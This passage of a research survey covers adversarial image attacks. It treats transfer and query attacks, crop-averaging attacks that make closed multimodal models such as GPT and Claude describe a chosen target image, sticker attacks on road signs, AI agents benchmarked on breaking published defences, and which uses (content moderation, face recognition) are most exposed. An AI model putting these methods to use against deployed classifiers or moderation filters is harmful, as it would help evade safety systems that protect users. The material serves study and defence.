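Yun and colleagues report strong detection under standard attacks and also test adaptive ones. The feature attacks of 2020 suggest a demanding test. A natural image of another class produces activations that agree across layers, so an attacker could try to copy them at several layers at once. The main question for any detector of this kind is whether a perturbation within the budget can achieve this.

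In *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Ballarin and colleagues (2025) combine adversarial training with a step that cleans the image, guided by a classifier's internal representations. They report higher robust accuracy than any earlier method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with somewhat lower clean accuracy. They attacked the whole system with methods designed for random defences, which is a much better test than attacking the classifier alone. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and "Ensemble everything everywhere" had also passed AutoAttack's version for random models. The result will be more convincing if the defence survives an attack that other researchers design specifically for it.

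## How much of a threat are these attacks to classifiers in use?

Companies usually keep their classifiers' weights secret, so an outsider cannot run PGD or AutoAttack on them directly. The outsider must instead use query attacks, which are guided by the classifier's outputs on many altered images, or transfer attacks, which are prepared on a similar public model.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. Its other criteria, according to the OECD's entry for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), are the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals and capabilities. The attacks below all take place after training and aim to cause a wrong output, so they differ mainly in what the attacker knows and can do.

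### Why an attack on one network can fool another

Suppose two linear classifiers do the same task, and the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors is 0.25. A change along the first classifier's gradient moves the second's score a quarter as far as the best change of the same L2 length would. The attacker therefore needs a change four times as long for the same effect, which may still be small. If the weight vectors pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine for CIFAR-10 images would be about 0.02, and the change would have to be about 50 times as long.

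Real networks seem to share such directions, but researchers disagree about why. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list about ten theories in *RobustBlack*, including similar decision boundaries, similar gradients and a shared reliance on patterns that people cannot see. They point out that researchers tested most of these on undefended networks, often with large perturbation budgets.

An attack tuned closely to one network also exploits quirks that other networks lack. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Intermediate Level Attack to reduce this problem. The method starts with an ordinary attack on a public network and records the change, a, that it causes in the activations at one middle layer. It then searches, within the same pixel budget, for an image whose change at that layer, b, gives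 the largest dot product b · a.

If a is (2, 1), for example, repeating the same change gives a dot product of 5. A change of (4, 1) gives 9, because it is longer and points in nearly the same direction. A change of (−1, 6) is longer still but gives only 4, because its direction is too different from that of a. The budget directly limits only the size of the change in the pixels, so the attack can lengthen the change at the middle layer without becoming more visible.

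Huang and colleagues made attacks on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and tested them on a DenseNet121. The first row shows results for an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next.

| First attack | DenseNet121 accuracy, first attack alone | DenseNet121 accuracy, with the middle-layer search |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, with momentum | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.4% | 41.7% |

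The Carlini–Wagner attack probably transfers badly because it stops soon after crossing the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary is in a different place. With the momentum attack, the middle-layer search raised the accuracy of the first network, a ResNet18, from 5.7% to 11.3%, so it weakened the attack on that network while strengthening it on the second. On ImageNet, with a budget of about 15/255, the search lowered a second network's accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7%.

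### Transfer to defended networks

Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The strongest changed about 90% of the labels an undefended ResNet-50 gave. Square Attack did best against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, changing 16% of the labels, and no purely transfer-based attack reached 3%.

This result corrects earlier reports. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) introduced BASES, which attacks a group of public models and uses the target's outputs to adjust each model's weight. The paper reported targeted success above 90% with fewer than three queries per image. In the newer tests, BASES changed 81% of the undefended network's labels but only 2.8% of the adversarially trained network's.

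Attackers can succeed more often against robust classifiers by using robust public models as their substitutes. This raised BASES's success rate from 1.3% to 12.6% against a highly robust Swin-L, but lowered it from 81% to 18% against the undefended ResNet-50. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the target was trained, even without access to its weights.

The test also exposed a weakness in systems that combine an ordinary network with a robust one, as MixedNUTS does. One such system ranked second of nine defended models under AutoAttack, but seven of the black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the system's ordinary network resembles the public models that attackers use to prepare their images.

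### Transfer to closed multimodal models

Many image systems now use multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. Attacks on these models often alter a picture so that its features match another image's, as Sabour and colleagues did in 2015, but they match the features on several public encoders at once. If a closed model's encoder is similar enough to the public ones, the model will describe the altered picture as if it showed the other image.

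*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with M-Attack, which compares a random crop of the attacked image with a random crop of the target at each step. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradients from successive crops were nearly perpendicular, even when the crops largely overlapped. In a vision transformer, even a small shift changes what each patch contains. The paper's new version of M-Attack averages the gradients from ten crops, which keeps what the crops have in common and weakens the rest.

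In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) concentrate the changes on the parts of the picture that most affect a public multimodal model's descriptions. They find these parts by hiding areas of the picture and seeing how the descriptions change. The table gives results for both attacks at 16/255. Neither attack queries the target while preparing the images.

| Attack by | Target model | Counted as successful | Description matched every keyword |
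|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 93% | 19% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 16% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 10% |

An attack counted as successful if an AI judge rated the two descriptions' similarity at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a loose standard, and the last column shows how much rarer close matches were. Each row covers only 100 image pairs, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points.

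The success rate also depends on the budget. A budget of 16/255 lets each pixel value change four times as much as in the standard ImageNet test. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the budget to 8/255, their attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs against the GPT-6 models. At 4/255, no attack they tried had a success rate above 20% on those models.

Newer OpenAI models seem harder to fool, since the original M-Attack succeeded only 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found a similar difference using an attack that alters both a picture and its caption. The attack succeeded on about 73% of pairs against two small GPT-4.1 models, but on 35% and 50% against two small GPT-5 models.

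Claude models do not show the same trend. M-Attack succeeded on 9% of pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test and on 85% against the newer Sonnet 5.5 in the other test. The two teams used different public encoders, which could explain much of the difference. Against Claude 3.7, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded 70% of the time when they prepared it on two encoders with 32-pixel patches, but only 6% of the time when they used two with 14-pixel patches. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 14-pixel encoders worked better, with a success rate of 92% compared with 59% for the 32-pixel ones. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker chose the wrong encoders.

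Reasoning about the image gave little protection. The new attack succeeded on 98% of pairs against o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about images before it answers. In some cases o3 detected odd marks in the image but still described the target.

### What queries add

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also ran a version of their transfer attack that queries the target model 121 times per image. Success rose by four to six percentage points, to 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For most purposes, an attacker with a good public model gains little from the extra queries.

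Attacks that rely on queries alone need more of them. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) changed groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, where Square Attack uses squares. They tested both on ImageNet networks at 4/255:

| Network and attack | Misclassified after 100 queries | Misclassified after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50, Square Attack | 47.6% | 84.6% |
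| Undefended ResNet-50, Superpixel Attack | 47.5% | 87.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square Attack | 40.4% | 46.7% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, Superpixel Attack | 44.4% | 50.2% |

These figures include images that the network misclassified before the attack, which make up most of the errors in the last two rows. Djilani and colleagues counted only the images whose labels the attack changed, so their figure for Square Attack on such a network was just 16%.

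An attacker with a copy of the program can easily run a thousand queries. A website's operator may notice a thousand nearly identical uploads, charge for them or block the account. Attacking 100 pictures at that rate would take 100,000 queries. Both attacks also need the score for each class, and many services return only a decision. SignFlip, which needs only the predicted label, changed fewer than 40% of the undefended network's labels in Djilani and colleagues' test.

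### Printed pictures, stickers and road signs

All the attacks above deliver exact pixel values to the classifier, which a camera does not preserve. In slides for a 2024 talk, Hammel showed an altered image of a 50 speed-limit sign that a classifier labeled as a stop sign with about 98% confidence. He warned that such attacks are very sensitive to camera noise, viewing angle, lighting and background.

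Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked ImageNet pictures, photographed them with a phone and found that a large share still fooled the classifier. The coarse changes from FGSM survived this process better than the finer ones from the iterative method. Attacks designed for the physical world use larger, visible changes and average over many distances, angles and lighting conditions as they search, just as attacks on randomised defences average over the defence's randomness.

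In the best-known example, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier gave the sign their chosen wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car, but it received pictures already cropped to the sign. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) tested signs from an early version of this work on two standard object detectors, which have to find the sign in the whole scene, and neither was fooled. A later attack designed for detectors made one of them miss a stickered stop sign in 63.5% of outdoor frames.

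A printed patch can fool a classifier without touching the object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed a sticker beside a banana on a table, and the classifier's output changed from "banana" to "toaster". Anyone looking at the table would see the sticker, so this attack works best where nobody is checking the scene.

A high error rate on single frames also need not lead to a wrong action if the vehicle combines many frames, a map and other sensors to recognise a sign. The sticker experiments tested the classifier or detector alone, so they cannot show how often a complete driving system would fail.

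### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research has drifted away from what attackers do. Their team included security researchers from companies such as Meta and Norton. They say abundant evidence suggests that real attackers rely on simple tactics.

Some of the evidence concerns phishing, in which a fake web page imitates a real company's site to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection, as well as entries to a 2021 competition to fool anti-phishing software. To get a copied logo past an image classifier, an attacker can blur, crop or stretch it. None of these changes requires computing a gradient, and a visitor in a hurry may not notice them.

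*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. This shows what was known in 2022, but such attacks would be hard to spot, because a successful one looks like an ordinary classification error and the altered picture may look normal to anyone who checks it. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that attackers have easier options more than it suggests that these attacks would fail.

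*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for software that detects network intrusions. Attackers do not have the detector's gradients, and outsiders cannot normally query it. Attackers also cannot freely change the measurements it uses, because these depend on one another.

These arguments are weaker for images. An attacker can change each pixel independently, and many image services accept uploads from anyone. The attacker also doesn't need the target's gradients if a similar model is public. The attacks on GPT-6 and Claude models used only gradients from encoders that anyone can download. Private classifiers built on shared encoders are even more exposed.

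Attackers do not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who searches in much the same way as a gradient attack but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. Square Attack does this for images. Real attackers who do not compute gradients might therefore still be able to automate an attack.

Attackers will usually choose the easiest method that works. A spammer who can get a picture through by cropping it has no reason to learn about PGD. Gradient attacks become worthwhile when simple edits stop working, or when the picture must still look untouched to a human reviewer. They could therefore become more common as classifiers get better at handling blurred and cropped images.

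### AI agents that break defences

The need for expertise has been another barrier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD broke image defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. Someone still had to adapt the code to each defence, and *AutoAdvExBench* measures this work.

The benchmark gives an AI agent a defence's code and asks it to produce adversarial images. Carlini and colleagues have extended their first results to a newer model and to a combination of agents:

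| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The research set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers. The exercises use many of the same ideas in code written to be easy to read, so the difference between the columns is largely due to the difficulty of working with real code.

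The details of the first version support this. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients from 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right remedy, even though researchers had published several.

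Most of these obstacles are programming problems, and AI models have become much better at programming since then. The attempts also cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, which could have helped the agents, but giving them the relevant attack paper did not noticeably raise their success.

AI agents can also improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models.

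*AutoAdvExBench* gives the agent the complete code and a working copy of the model, so it shows that expertise is becoming easier to obtain but provides no evidence that secret models are becoming easier to access. Automation most helps attackers whose target runs on a public model, or on a phone or other device from which they can extract the weights. It also helps defenders, who can have an agent attack a new defence before anyone relies on it.

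### Which uses are most exposed?

The threat depends on how much of the image an attacker controls, how often they can try, and whether an easier method would work. The comparison below is based on these conditions, not on measured attack rates.

| Use | How the image arrives | What the attacker learns from each try | Easier alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | The attacker uploads a file | Whether the platform accepts or removes it | Crop, blur or cover part of the picture |
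| Face recognition | A file or a live camera | Whether the face matches | Hide the face or use someone else's photo |
| Driving | A camera on a moving vehicle | Usually nothing | Cover or remove the sign |
| Medical imaging | A scanner inside a hospital | Usually nothing | Alter the written report |

Content moderation is probably the most exposed of the four. The attacker chooses every pixel of the file, has a motive and can open new accounts to try again. Platforms often resize and recompress pictures, which can weaken a finely tuned change, but an attacker can upload a test picture and see how the platform responds. The attacker can also exceed a budget of 4/255, because a visible change is acceptable as long as other users still recognise the picture. Robust accuracy at a small budget can therefore overstate how well a filter would resist attacks.

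The threat to face recognition depends on how the system gets its image. An online identity check that accepts an uploaded photo resembles content moderation but usually allows fewer attempts. At a border gate, the attacker has to wear or carry the change in front of a camera, under lighting they do not control and often within sight of staff. Avoiding a match should also be easier than matching a particular person, for the same reason that untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones.

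Attacks on driving systems could do more harm, but the attacker has less control. A sticker on a sign has to work as the distance, angle and light change, on a system whose cameras and software the attacker may not know. An attacker who owns the same model of car can practise on it, which makes this somewhat easier. Vandals can already cause accidents by removing a stop sign, but an altered sign might go unnoticed for longer because human drivers would still read it correctly.

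In medical imaging, outsiders rarely supply the image. The more likely attacker is someone with access to the hospital's files, or a clinic that submits its own scans with an insurance claim. The clinic's case resembles content moderation, because the sender benefits if the classifier is wrong. An insurer that decides such claims automatically would therefore be more exposed than a hospital where a radiologist reads the same scan.
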